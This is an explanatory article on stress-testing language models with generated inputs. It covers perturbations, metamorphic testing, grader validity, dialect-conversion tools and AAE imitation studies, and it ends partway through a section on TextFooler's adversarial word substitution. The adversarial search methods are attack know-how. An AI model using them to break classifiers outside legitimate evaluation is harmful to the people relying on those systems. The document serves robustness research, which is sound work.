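# Adversarial and Simulated Test Cases for Language Model Robustness

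## What it means to test a language model with generated inputs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. Developers evaluate models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and most of these questions are written in clean, standard prose. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that real messages usually contain typing errors. They also contain dialect, incomplete sentences and phrasings that nobody on a test team would think of. Collecting enough of these messages from real people is slow and expensive, especially for the rare ones. Developers therefore generate test inputs by writing rules that alter existing questions, running search algorithms that look for wordings the model handles badly, or having a second language model write the inputs.

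Generating test inputs this way takes few resources. Its usefulness depends on whether the tests find failures that real people would also encounter, and whether real users get better service when developers repair a model based on those tests. It also depends on how much, if at all, the repair worsens service for people the model already served well.

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle returns. The model can use software tools to look up orders and issue refunds, so it is called an agent. A customer writes, "I bought a pair of boots last week, order 4471. They are too small and I haven't worn them. Can I return them for a refund?" The shop takes back unworn goods within 30 days, so the model should refund order 4471.

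That message is in Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in most US benchmarks. A speaker of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) might write, "Them boots I got last week, order 4471, they too small and I ain't never wore them. Can I send them back for a refund?" The dropped "are" and the double negative follow AAVE's own grammatical rules, so neither is a mistake. Someone typing on a phone might send "i bougth boots last week order 4471, there to small, havent worn them, can i retrun for refund". All of these customers should get the same refund. A change to the input that should not change the correct answer is called a perturbation.

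A fourth customer opens with "hi, the boots didn't work out". The agent has to find out which order the customer means, whether the boots are unworn, and whether the customer wants money or another size. Testing this takes a whole conversation, in which someone has to answer the agent's questions. Developers usually have another language model, called a user simulator, play the customer.

### The test cycle

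Testing starts from a seed, which is an existing input such as a benchmark question or a message from the shop's records. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A generator then turns the seed into variants. It may be a list of spelling rules, a dialect converter or a language model told to rephrase. A generator is adversarial if it uses the tested model's responses to look for inputs on which that model fails.

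Next, the tester has to check that each variant keeps the original meaning. A rule that swaps neighbouring characters will eventually turn order 4471 into 4417, which is someone else's order, so a refund on 4471 is no longer the right result. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a variant as sound if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A language model checked the variants, and three experts also checked the riskiest changes. These checks found the crucial information intact in 99.8% of cases.

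Other generators are less reliable. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran more than half a million tests on three models and examined 967 apparent failures by hand, of which about 62% were real. The most common cause of a false alarm was a variant that had changed too much or too little, such as a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, a misspelling that made "capital" unrecognizable.

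Even a low rate of broken variants distorts the results, because these variants are concentrated among the failures. If 20 of 1,000 variants have lost their meaning, and a model is marked wrong on all 20 and also fails on 5% of the 980 sound ones, the tester sees 69 failures, of which 20, or 29%, are false.

The model then runs on each input, preferably several times, because it can respond differently to the same message. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 tests that had failed once. In ten runs, 62% of them failed more often than not, and 28% failed every time. A single failure is therefore evidence of a weakness, but it may be partly due to chance.

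A grader, which may be a rule, a model or a person, decides whether each response is correct. Developers can then address the failures by giving the model clearer instructions, fixing the surrounding software, or training the model further on cases like the ones it failed. The retest needs new variants, since the model may have memorized the old ones. It also needs ordinary inputs, which are unaltered and mostly in standard language, to catch anything the repair broke.

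### Why the grader is hard to build

Grading an agent that handles refunds takes more than checking the shop's database for the refund. In Anthropic's worked example, the refund must exist and stay within a limit, the agent must have verified the customer's identity, and the conversation must not exceed ten turns. A second model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Checks in code are fast and cheap, but they reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to calibrate them against human judgments. Human graders are the standard for judging the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

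Strict grading can make a model look less robust than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions under twelve differently worded instructions. With a conventional automatic scoring rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the instructions. When another language model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. Strict grading can also fail a good solution that the test's designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes its model Opus 4.5 failing a test because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the simulated customer better than the expected solution.

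Graders can also be too lenient. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated retail or airline customer, and the score depends mainly on the final state of a database. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules say cannot be changed, and the correct final state is then an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They distinguish two requirements for such a test. Task validity means that only an agent with the skill in question should be able to solve a task, and outcome validity means that a pass should show that the agent completed it.

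### A known relation in place of a known answer

Testers often don't have a correct answer to compare an output against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever tells the tester that an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without one. For example, a program might report that the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads has length 34. On a large network, a person can hardly check that answer. But the shortest route is the same length in both directions, so the tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again. If the second answer isn't 34, the tester has found a bug without knowing the true length.

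The general form is an implication between a relation among inputs and a relation among outputs:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the program under test. For the boots, R_in is "x₂ is a rewording of x₁" and R_out is "both lead to the same refund". The relation does the grader's work, and it does so for any message the shop has ever received, with no one writing down correct answers first.

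The method's weakness is that two wrong answers can agree. An agent that refuses every return passes because it gives the same answer in every dialect. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by using datasets with known answers. In about 27% of their tests, the relation held although the answer to the original input was wrong. In about 11%, the relation broke although the original answer was right, and an ordinary benchmark would have missed those failures. The method can therefore supplement answer keys where they exist, but it cannot replace them.

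In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to language with CheckList, a method that has three types of test. Their examples come from programs that label tweets about airlines as positive, negative or neutral.

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple inputs with known answers, often from a template such as "I didn't love the food" with the verb and noun varied. Google's commercial service failed 76.4% of one such batch on negation. The shop's version would be a few hundred one-line return requests that no clerk would get wrong.
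- An invariance test applies a perturbation and requires the same output. Swapping two adjacent letters changed the verdicts of three commercial services on between 5.6% and 10.4% of tweets.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should never make it more positive, yet Google's service failed 34.6% of the time. For the boots, adding "I wore them hiking all weekend" should never make a refund more likely.

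Only the minimum functionality test needs an answer key.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had eighteen practitioners spend two hours each testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's list of skills and its templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without help. A Microsoft team found many new bugs in a single session of about five hours, even though its product had been through years of customer complaints and fixes. This is good evidence that generated tests can find failures that complaints had not revealed. It doesn't show whether customers rarely encountered those failures or encountered them without reporting them.

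### Average case, worst case and the robustness gap

Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Any figure for it presupposes a decision about which changes those are, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes that decision a precondition of the formal definition. Given a set of allowed changes, let s(x) be 1 if the grader accepts the response to input x and 0 if not. With n original inputs xᵢ, and m variants xᵢⱼ of each:

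Original performance = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)

Average-case robustness = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(xᵢⱼ)

Worst-case robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ s(xᵢⱼ)

Robustness gap = original performance − performance on the variants (average or worst case)

The worst-case formula counts an input as handled only if the model handles every one of its variants. Worst-case and average-case robustness can therefore differ widely. Suppose the shop tests 100 requests with ten variants each, and the agent handles 90 of the originals and 850 of the 1,000 variants. Average-case robustness is 85%, a gap of 5 points from the score on the originals. If the 150 failures are spread over 60 different requests, worst-case robustness is 40% and the gap is 50 points. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), which is about machine learning in general, defines an intermediate measure that counts an input as failed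 only when more than a chosen share of its variants fail. With a tolerance of 20%, and 25 requests on which three or more variants fail, the shop's agent scores 75%.

Real models show the same spread. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a set and estimated how often a model's answer would beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama 2 70B, an open model, the figure was 32.2% on the original wordings, 29.2% on average over all eleven wordings, and 9.4% on the worst wording of each request. The drop from the original wordings is therefore 3 points for the average and about 23 for the worst case. Some of the larger drop may be noise, because if scores vary from run to run, the lowest of eleven will fall below the average even where wording makes no difference. The worst wordings also differed almost completely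 from model to model, which is a reason to use the tested model's own responses when searching for them.

Average scores can also stay steady while individual answers change. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, only 73% of the questions that human graders checked got the same verdict under all twelve wordings of the instruction.

Romanou and colleagues report a measure between these two, the average drop caused by the most damaging kind of change within a family. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change (typing errors, split words, stray spaces) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures was used.

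### Users' inputs and a generator's inputs

Average-case robustness depends on how often each kind of variant occurs, and the mixture a generator produces differs from the mixture users send. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of standard messages, 10% of misspelled ones and 30% of those in dialect. If 80% of customers write standard English, 15% misspell and 5% write in dialect, the overall failure rate is 7%. A test set split equally among the three gives 15%. Both rates are correct for their own mixtures, but customers who write in dialect face a 30% failure rate even when the overall rate is 7%.

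Engineers call the distribution of users' inputs the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed estimating it before choosing any seeds, then looking for failures among the inputs users are likely to send. They cite an old finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear, and they argue that looking for such bugs wastes a limited testing budget. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) sets out the case for looking anyway, which is that developers seldom know the operational profile precisely and some systems have to be reliable even in rare situations. Rare inputs also matter more at scale, since a shop with a million conversations a month will meet a one-in-100,000 phrasing about ten times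 a month.

Developers can correct for a difference in the mixture of inputs by reweighting the results, but it is harder to correct for a model failing at a different rate on generated dialect messages than on real ones. This may happen because a converter uses only the best-known features of AAVE, or uses more of them at once than any speaker would. Converted text at best approximates natural dialect data, which is what speakers write for their own purposes. Paraphrases may also differ from real inputs in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a language model lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, and they suggest that a model's rewording may tidy the question and make it easier. Transfer is the extent to which a result on generated inputs also holds for real users' inputs, and measuring it requires real users' inputs.

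### Points and percentages

Reports of successful repairs usually give the reduction in errors as either an absolute or a relative figure. If the failure rate on dialect messages falls from 20% to 12%, the absolute reduction is 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. Both are correct, but the relative figure sounds much better. A fall from 2% to 1.2% is also a 40% reduction, but it prevents only 8 failures per thousand messages, compared with 80 for the fall from 20% to 12%.

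Comparing a repair's benefits and harms requires counting the users affected, based on each group's actual share of users. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 customers write in dialect, and the repair lowers their failure rate from 20% to 12% but raises the rate for the other 900 from 4% to 5%. Eight fewer customers who write in dialect would then miss out on a refund, but nine more of the other customers would.

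## Generating dialect, spelling and style variants

To measure how often its agent fails on dialect messages, the shop needs dialect messages with known correct answers. The easiest way to get them is to have a program convert the shop's own standard-language messages. The program doesn't need data on the tested model's errors, so one converted set can test any number of models, and developers can compare the scores directly. But the program also doesn't search for messages that cause failures, so the value of the test depends on how closely the converted text resembles what people write.

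### From a linguistic atlas to a rewritten sentence

Several later converters either borrow from a system called Multi-VALUE or measure themselves against it. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote rules for 189 grammatical features that occur in 50 dialects of English. The features come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which 87 linguists recorded 235 features across 75 varieties and rated how common each feature is in each variety. Conversion takes four steps:

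1. Software parses the sentence. It labels each word's part of speech and links each word to the one it depends on.
2. The converter looks up the target dialect in the atlas and collects its features.
3. It decides at random whether to apply each feature. The probability is 100% for obligatory features, 60% for those that are neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for rare ones, and 0% where the atlas records an absence or has no information.
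4. For each selected feature, a rule checks whether the sentence has the structure it needs and, if so, rewrites it.

For example, the message "She is returning the boots because she doesn't want any store credit" might be rewritten in a dialect with three relevant features, where the atlas rates the first as obligatory and the other two as neither pervasive nor rare.

The first rule deletes a form of "be" that serves as an auxiliary to an "-ing" verb. The parser has linked "is" to "returning", so the rule removes "is". The second rule turns "doesn't" into "don't". The third produces negative concord, in which a negative verb makes other words in the clause negative too, so "any" becomes "no". With all three changes, the message is "She returning the boots because she don't want no store credit."

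The first change always happens, and each of the other two happens 60% of the time. All three changes therefore appear in 36% of runs (0.6 × 0.6), only one of the two optional changes appears in 48%, and neither appears in 16%. A tester can switch on one rule at a time to find out which feature makes a model fail.

The converter needs the parse because the same word can have different roles. "Her" is an object in "give it to her" and a possessive in "her cart", and a search-and-replace would treat them alike. Some rules also rearrange whole phrases. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive built on "give", so "John was scolded by his boss" becomes "John give his boss scold". The rule finds the subject, inserts "give", moves "his boss" in front of the verb and removes the verb's ending.

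The rules change only grammar. Ziems and colleagues left vocabulary out because it doesn't follow general rules, and many dialects lack the written collections needed to learn it. The atlas is also based on linguists' interviews with speakers, so its spellings may differ from those speakers type. Some features also need information that a standard sentence lacks. For example, a few dialects have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more, but "they" can refer to any number of people.

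### What speakers made of the rules

Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to judge about 19,000 pairs, each made up of a standard sentence and its conversion. Three speakers saw each pair and marked any change that was ungrammatical in their own dialect. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to score, 74 were more than 95% accurate by majority vote, and none fell below 81%.

These results are good, but they cover only about half of the features. The speakers were also unevenly spread across dialects, with 29 speaking Chicano English, 11 speaking Indian English and only one speaking urban AAVE. Most of the evidence for the rules that produce AAVE must therefore come from speakers of other dialects that share its features.

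Speakers accepted whole converted questions less often than single rules. The team converted 7,983 questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages. The rules changed 21.6% of the questions for Chicano English and 85.4% for Indian English. Speakers found nothing ungrammatical in 82.7% of the changed Chicano English questions, but in only 66.1% of the changed Indian English ones.

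Small errors accumulate when many rules apply to a sentence. If each rule is right with probability q, and k rules apply independently, the whole sentence is right with probability qᵏ. At q = 0.95, the probability is 95% for one rule, 86% for three and 66% for eight. Multi-VALUE has 90 features for Indian English and 30 for Chicano English, and Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the higher density of features in Indian English.

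Independent errors probably explain only part of the problem. Eight rules would rarely apply to a question as short as "What was it called?", and most of the scored rules were more than 95% accurate. Rules can also interfere with one another. On the annotators' screen, "What was it called?" had become "What-all have been it called?" Some dialects have "what-all", and some use the present perfect where standard English uses the simple past, but the combination puts "been" where no speaker would.

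That question still asks for a name, so its correct answer hasn't changed. But if a model fails on it, the tester learns little about how the model serves speakers of Indian English. The speakers rewrote or removed the faulty changes, which left 1,498 questions in Chicano English and 5,289 in Indian English. Ziems and colleagues used these corrected sets to check models they had trained on converted text.

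### Noise in characters, subwords and sounds

Adding random noise to text requires neither a dialect atlas nor dialect speakers. *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023) describes a procedure that alters each word with probability p, at one randomly chosen position. Any new letter comes from the language's alphabet, so noise in German can include "ä" or "ß". Numbers are left alone, so order number 4471 would stay intact. At p = 10%, a 20-word message has two altered words on average and about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of staying unchanged.

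Such noise is used to imitate dialect because related varieties often differ by a letter, as "color" and "colour" do, but it lacks the regularity of real variation. A British writer puts the "u" in "colour", "favour" and "honour" every time, while the noise might add a letter to one of these words, drop one from another and leave the third alone.

*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) compares character noise with two kinds of subword noise. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words (subwords) from a fixed vocabulary. Software called a tokenizer builds them by merging characters that often occur together. One subword method, BPE dropout, skips some of these merges at random, so the model might receive "returning" as "re", "turn" and "ing" even though the customer's text is unchanged. This imitates one effect of a misspelling, which also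 breaks a word into unusual fragments, but only a developer who controls the tokenizer can use it.

The other method replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. This damages the meaning much more, so the study replaces at most 5% of tokens. Even so, a 30-token message could lose one or two, possibly including part of the order number. The method is therefore a poor source of test cases, though it may still be useful for training, which was its purpose in this study.

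Phonological noise follows regular patterns, unlike random letter changes. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) create artificial dialects by replacing sounds with similar ones according to a fixed scheme. In their Italian example, "sta per accadere" ("is about to happen") becomes "zta ber accadere". Separate probabilities control how often sounds, word endings, function words (such as "of" and "the") and content words change. To imitate an average distance between related languages, they set these at 5% for sounds, 30% for endings, 50% for function words and 0.1% for content words. Raising the probabilities produces a more distant dialect.

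Bafna and colleagues use these artificial dialects to prepare translation models for real dialects that lack training data. As tests, the artificial dialects measure how well a model handles a given amount of regular change. Its performance on a real dialect, such as Sicilian, may differ.

### Rules for colloquial German

German has no counterpart to eWAVE. For *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024) reviewed more than thirty linguistic works and wrote 18 rules. One puts an article before a person's name, so that "Franz Kafka" becomes "der Franz Kafka". Another puts the family name first. Others turn "größer als" ("bigger than") into "größer wie", and "ich koche Suppe" ("I'm cooking soup") into "ich bin Suppe am kochen". Some of these forms are common across German-speaking areas, while others are regional.

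Artemova and colleagues applied the rules to requests for virtual assistants. These assistants have to recognise what the user wants (the intent) and pick out details such as names and dates (the slots). Across six models, accuracy on intents fell by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the score for slots fell by 21 points. In the shop, the system would usually still recognise a refund request but would often get the item or the date wrong. The models tested were much smaller than the ones behind current chat assistants, so the size of the drop may be different for those.

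Two German speakers rated 200 of the converted sentences for fluency on a five-point scale and gave the same score only 54% of the time. They disagreed most sharply over a rule that changes the order of verbs at the end of a clause, turning "kommen will" ("wants to come") into "will kommen". One rater, who had never encountered this construction, gave these sentences an average of 1. The other, who didn't come from a region that uses it but had read the research on it, gave them an average of 5. The team kept all the rules, arguing that people can reasonably differ about what is acceptable.

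This disagreement also affects how to read the English results. Native speakers can judge only the variety they know, and labels such as "Indian English" and "AAVE" cover many local varieties. A low score may mean that the rule is wrong or that the rater speaks a different local variety.

### Rewriting by language models

Hand-written rules take a lot of work and don't change vocabulary. A language model can change grammar, words and spelling at once, given only an instruction. Developers have to decide how much guidance to give it.

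In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o only three example sentences from the atlas for each of five dialects and asked it to rewrite questions from 12 benchmarks. Native speakers rated a random sample of 120 rewrites, and the average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. Language models acting as judges also preferred the rewrites to Multi-VALUE's in 74% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the dialect and task. The speakers' ratings are better evidence than the models' preferences because GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and was also one of the judges.

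Gupta and colleagues then discarded rewrites that scored above 0.7 against the original on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words and short phrases two texts share. This made the benchmark harder but less like real traffic, in which many dialect speakers' messages differ from standard English by only a word or two. On grade-school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.9% in AAVE and 89.5% in standard English when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 84.1% in AAVE and 90.3% in standard English. These gaps come from heavily altered text, where rewriting mistakes are probably also most common.

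In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the atlas's list of features but had a model apply them. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a two-part guideline on how to tell whether the feature fits a sentence and how to make the change. To use "she" for an object, for example, the model applying the guideline must first find an object and a pronoun that refers to it. Gemma 2 worked through the guidelines in random order. After each change, Llama 3.3 checked whether the meaning was still the same, and the system undid the change if it was not. On average, about two features fitted each question.

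Trans-EnV covers 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learners' English, one for each combination of ten first languages and two levels of proficiency. Lee and colleagues identified the features of learners' English by running a grammar checker over large collections of essays, then testing which errors were significantly associated with a given first language among learners at the same level. Across seven models, accuracy fell by up to 12.5% on dialects and up to 46.3% on learners' English.

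Some of the larger drop may come from damaged questions. In one worked example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" turns into "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can guess the meaning, but having to guess makes a mathematics problem harder for reasons other than the variety of English.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) traced such faults to the guidelines and to the atlas itself. One model-written guideline illustrated a change of tense by turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". The converter learned from this to delete expressions of time. In the boots example, it would delete "last week", the purchase date the agent needs to apply the 30-day limit.

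The atlas was also out of date. Native linguists re-rated its features for how current users write, and their ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of the features. In Trans-EnV's Irish English, a customer asking for household tips says "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. Some entries were also too vague. One allows any plural form of "you", so a converter may write "y'all" where the dialect uses "youse".

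DialectLLM therefore starts from features that native linguists have approved and adds vocabulary and spelling. In its Irish version, "organize my linen closet" becomes "organise me hot press". Models filled the gaps in the word lists but introduced new errors, such as changing "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant". Oh and colleagues added further checks to catch these errors.

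For each of six dialects, three native speakers compared DialectLLM's text with Trans-EnV's and preferred DialectLLM's in about 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that linguists' corrections help, but it doesn't show that either system's text is close to what people write. In another experiment, the model Qwen3-8B identified the dialect of real texts 58.3% of the time after training on DialectLLM's conversations, up from 38.9%, so at least some of the generated features must also occur in natural writing. DialectLLM covers nine national or regional varieties, such as Nigerian and Scottish English, but not AAVE.

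Writing style also varies within a dialect. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) gives a language model a description of a person, including age, education, occupation and a hobby, and asks it to rewrite a benchmark question as that person would. A further check confirms that the rewrite keeps the original content. The paper then compares this version with a second model rewrite, in standard English, instead of with the original question. This is a sensible control because a model's rewording can itself make a question easier, as Romanou and colleagues suspected of their paraphrases.

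A persona contains no information about language, though, so the model has to infer how a 60-year-old welder writes, and it may produce a stereotype. The method also rewrites the passage that the question is about. In the shop example, this would put the returns policy into the customer's style, whereas in reality only the customer's message would vary. For this reason, Ziems and colleagues changed only the questions.

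### How closely models imitate African American English

Two studies compared model-written African American English (AAE, many researchers' term for AAVE) with text from people, and their results seem to conflict.

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) collected 8,654 judgments from 228 Black Americans. Each rater saw the beginning of an interview answer or a tweet, followed by a continuation from either the original speaker or one of three models. The models had been given two to five real examples of African American English (AAE). Raters scored the continuations on six measures, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, without knowing who had written them.

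For the interviews, the models did as well as people on most measures. Raters found the models' continuations about as coherent as the human ones and no more mocking or offensive. They also agreed more strongly that GPT-4o-mini's text contained features of AAE (1.18, compared with 0.18 for the human text) and that it sounded like something a Black American would say (1.01, compared with 0.39). Sandoval and colleagues read the results as encouraging but acknowledge that a score above the human one may mean the text has too many AAE features. The problems were clearer with tweets, where Llama 3's continuations scored 0.14 for mocking AAE and the originals scored −0.79.

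Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted dialect features instead of asking for opinions. They had three models write interviews and tweets in AAVE without examples, then compared the models' text with 272 recorded interviews and about 111,000 real tweets. This table shows how often three of the seven features appeared per 10,000 sentences. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be working".

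| Feature and setting | People | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord, interviews | 515 | 23 | 231 | 188 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 1 | 159 | 254 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |

Models can both underuse and overuse dialect features, and the same model can do both. GPT-4o-mini wrote habitual "be" about a third as often as people did in interviews and twice as often in tweets. The models also tended to use features in different contexts than people did. They never used some features with several of the subjects that people used them with most often, such as "ain't" with "she" in the interviews. Dunlap and McCoy read a sample of the interviews and found many stories about absent fathers,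 gangs and escaping the neighbourhood through basketball.

The counts for rare features are less certain than they look. A program detected the features, with at least 96% accuracy for every feature on a small hand-labelled sample. But even a 1% error rate could produce up to 100 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, which is more than the number of times people used habitual "be". The shortage of negative concord in GPT-4o-mini's interviews is much more reliable evidence because the gap is so large.

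The two studies are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues gave their models real examples and the start of a real text, while Dunlap and McCoy gave only an instruction, and this alone could account for much of the difference in results. The studies also measured different properties. A rater can tell whether one paragraph sounds right, but not whether a feature appears too often across a thousand paragraphs. A generator can therefore produce convincing individual messages and still get the frequency of features wrong across the whole set, which affects average-case robustness.

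### Starting from real tweets

Conversion can also start from dialect text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) presents REAL-AAE, a collection built from tweets by accounts that earlier researchers had linked to African American users by location and social network. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. This produced 17,479 sets, each containing the original, the standard version and the back-translation. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the sets and agreed in 91.3% of cases on whether the meaning had survived.

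In REAL-AAE, the dialect text is natural and the standard text is artificial. Any conversion mistakes are therefore in the standard text, where the converting model is less likely to make them. The back-translation helps separate the effect of dialect from the effect of translation. If the tested model treats the original and the back-translation alike but the standard version differently, dialect is the more likely cause.

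Six open models labeled the sentiment of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The audit then kept only the cases in which a model had given the two AAE versions the same label and the speakers had judged the back-translation natural. Even in these cases, Gemma 3 gave the standard version a different label 13% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 48% of the time. Llama 3.1 also often gave the two AAE versions different labels, so its labels are unstable in general, and the 48% is probably not all due to dialect.

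The audit then compared the probabilities each model assigned to standard and AAE continuations of a tweet's opening words. All six gave the standard continuation a higher probability, even when the opening was in AAE. Results were mixed when the models had to choose between the two explicitly. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 was close to an even split. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% on a separate portion of the collection. The bias towards standard English was strongest in tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody", a form of negative concord. The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by adjusting the models' internal activations.

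This experiment has a confound because Gemini wrote the standard continuations, while people wrote the AAE ones. Language models usually assign higher probabilities to text by other models than to tweets, which have irregular spelling and abrupt changes of subject. Some of the apparent bias against AAE may therefore be a bias towards machine-written prose. Repeating the comparison with the back-translations, which Gemini also wrote, would help separate the two.

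If the bias is real, it matters for models that generate dialect as well as models that read it, because a generator that favours standard continuations will tend to drift back to standard grammar as it writes. Oh and colleagues saw this drift even in the best models they tried, and even when the instructions forbade it, so they applied grammatical rules one at a time.

The missing features are unlikely to be random. Negative concord triggered the strongest bias in all six models in the audit, and the three models in Dunlap and McCoy's study all underused it in interviews. If tested models also handle such features worst, a generated test set will leave out the messages most likely to cause failures, and the shop will underestimate the failure rate for its AAVE-speaking customers. Using a model to check meaning, as Trans-EnV does, could make this worse, because a checker that misinterprets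 habitual "be" may reject a correct rewrite for changing the meaning.

Developers can check generated messages by counting the dialect features and comparing the counts with natural dialect data from a similar setting. Simply asking for more dialect can't fix the errors, because models overuse some features and underuse others, depending on the model and setting. Examples and filters also push the text towards more features than people use.

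Tweets and interviews may not be similar enough to the messages a shop receives. Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a model to use AAE. They favoured standard English in software that completes their emails, but were more open to software that adapts to how they write when it completes text messages. If customers write to a shop more as they write emails, their messages will contain fewer features of AAE than their tweets do, and a test set that matches Twitter will overstate how often those features appear in messages to the agent.

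## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Unlike a dialect converter, an adversarial generator uses the tested model's responses to choose what to try next. This can uncover rare failures in far fewer attempts, but it also finds unclear questions and mistaken answer keys, so its designer needs a way to distinguish these from real failures.

### Replacing the words that matter most

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which generates test cases for models that sort text into categories. Given a sentence with a known correct label and access to the model's probability for each label, TextFooler replaces a few words so that the model picks a different label.

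Suppose the shop has a small model that sorts messages into refund requests and exchange requests. It gives "Please refund the boots because they pinch" a 92% probability of being a refund request. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. If the label stays the same, the importance of word wᵢ is

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

where X is the sentence, X∖wᵢ is the sentence without that word, and F_Y is the probability of the correct label Y. If the deletion changes the label to Z, the formula also adds the rise in the probability of Z, which is F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X).

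Suppose deleting "refund" lowers the probability of a refund request from 92% to 41% and raises the probability of an exchange from 8% to 59%. The importance of "refund" is then 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02. Deleting "pinch" lowers the refund probability only to 81%, so its importance is 0.11, and the importance of "boots" is only 0.02. TextFooler skips function words such as "the".

TextFooler then starts with "refund" and collects up to 50 words that tend to appear in similar contexts. It keeps those with the same part of speech, drops any that make the sentence too different from the original according to an automatic similarity score, and runs the model on the sentence with each remaining replacement. If any replacements change the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence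 most and moves on to the next word. Here "repay" might lower the probability to 64%, and changing "pinch" to "nip" might then lower it to 44%, which flips the label. The output is "Please repay the boots because they nip."

A clerk would probably still read that as a refund request, but no customer would write it. Worse, TextFooler could replace "refund" with "exchange", which appears in similar sentences and so could pass the similarity checks. The model would then correctly change its label to exchange, but TextFooler would record a failure.

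On short movie reviews, Jin and colleagues lowered the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 Google model, from 86% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. This took an average of 166 queries per review. A small classifier can process that many queries quickly, but the same search is slower on an agent because each query may be a whole conversation and there is no single probability to track.

### How many of these failures were real

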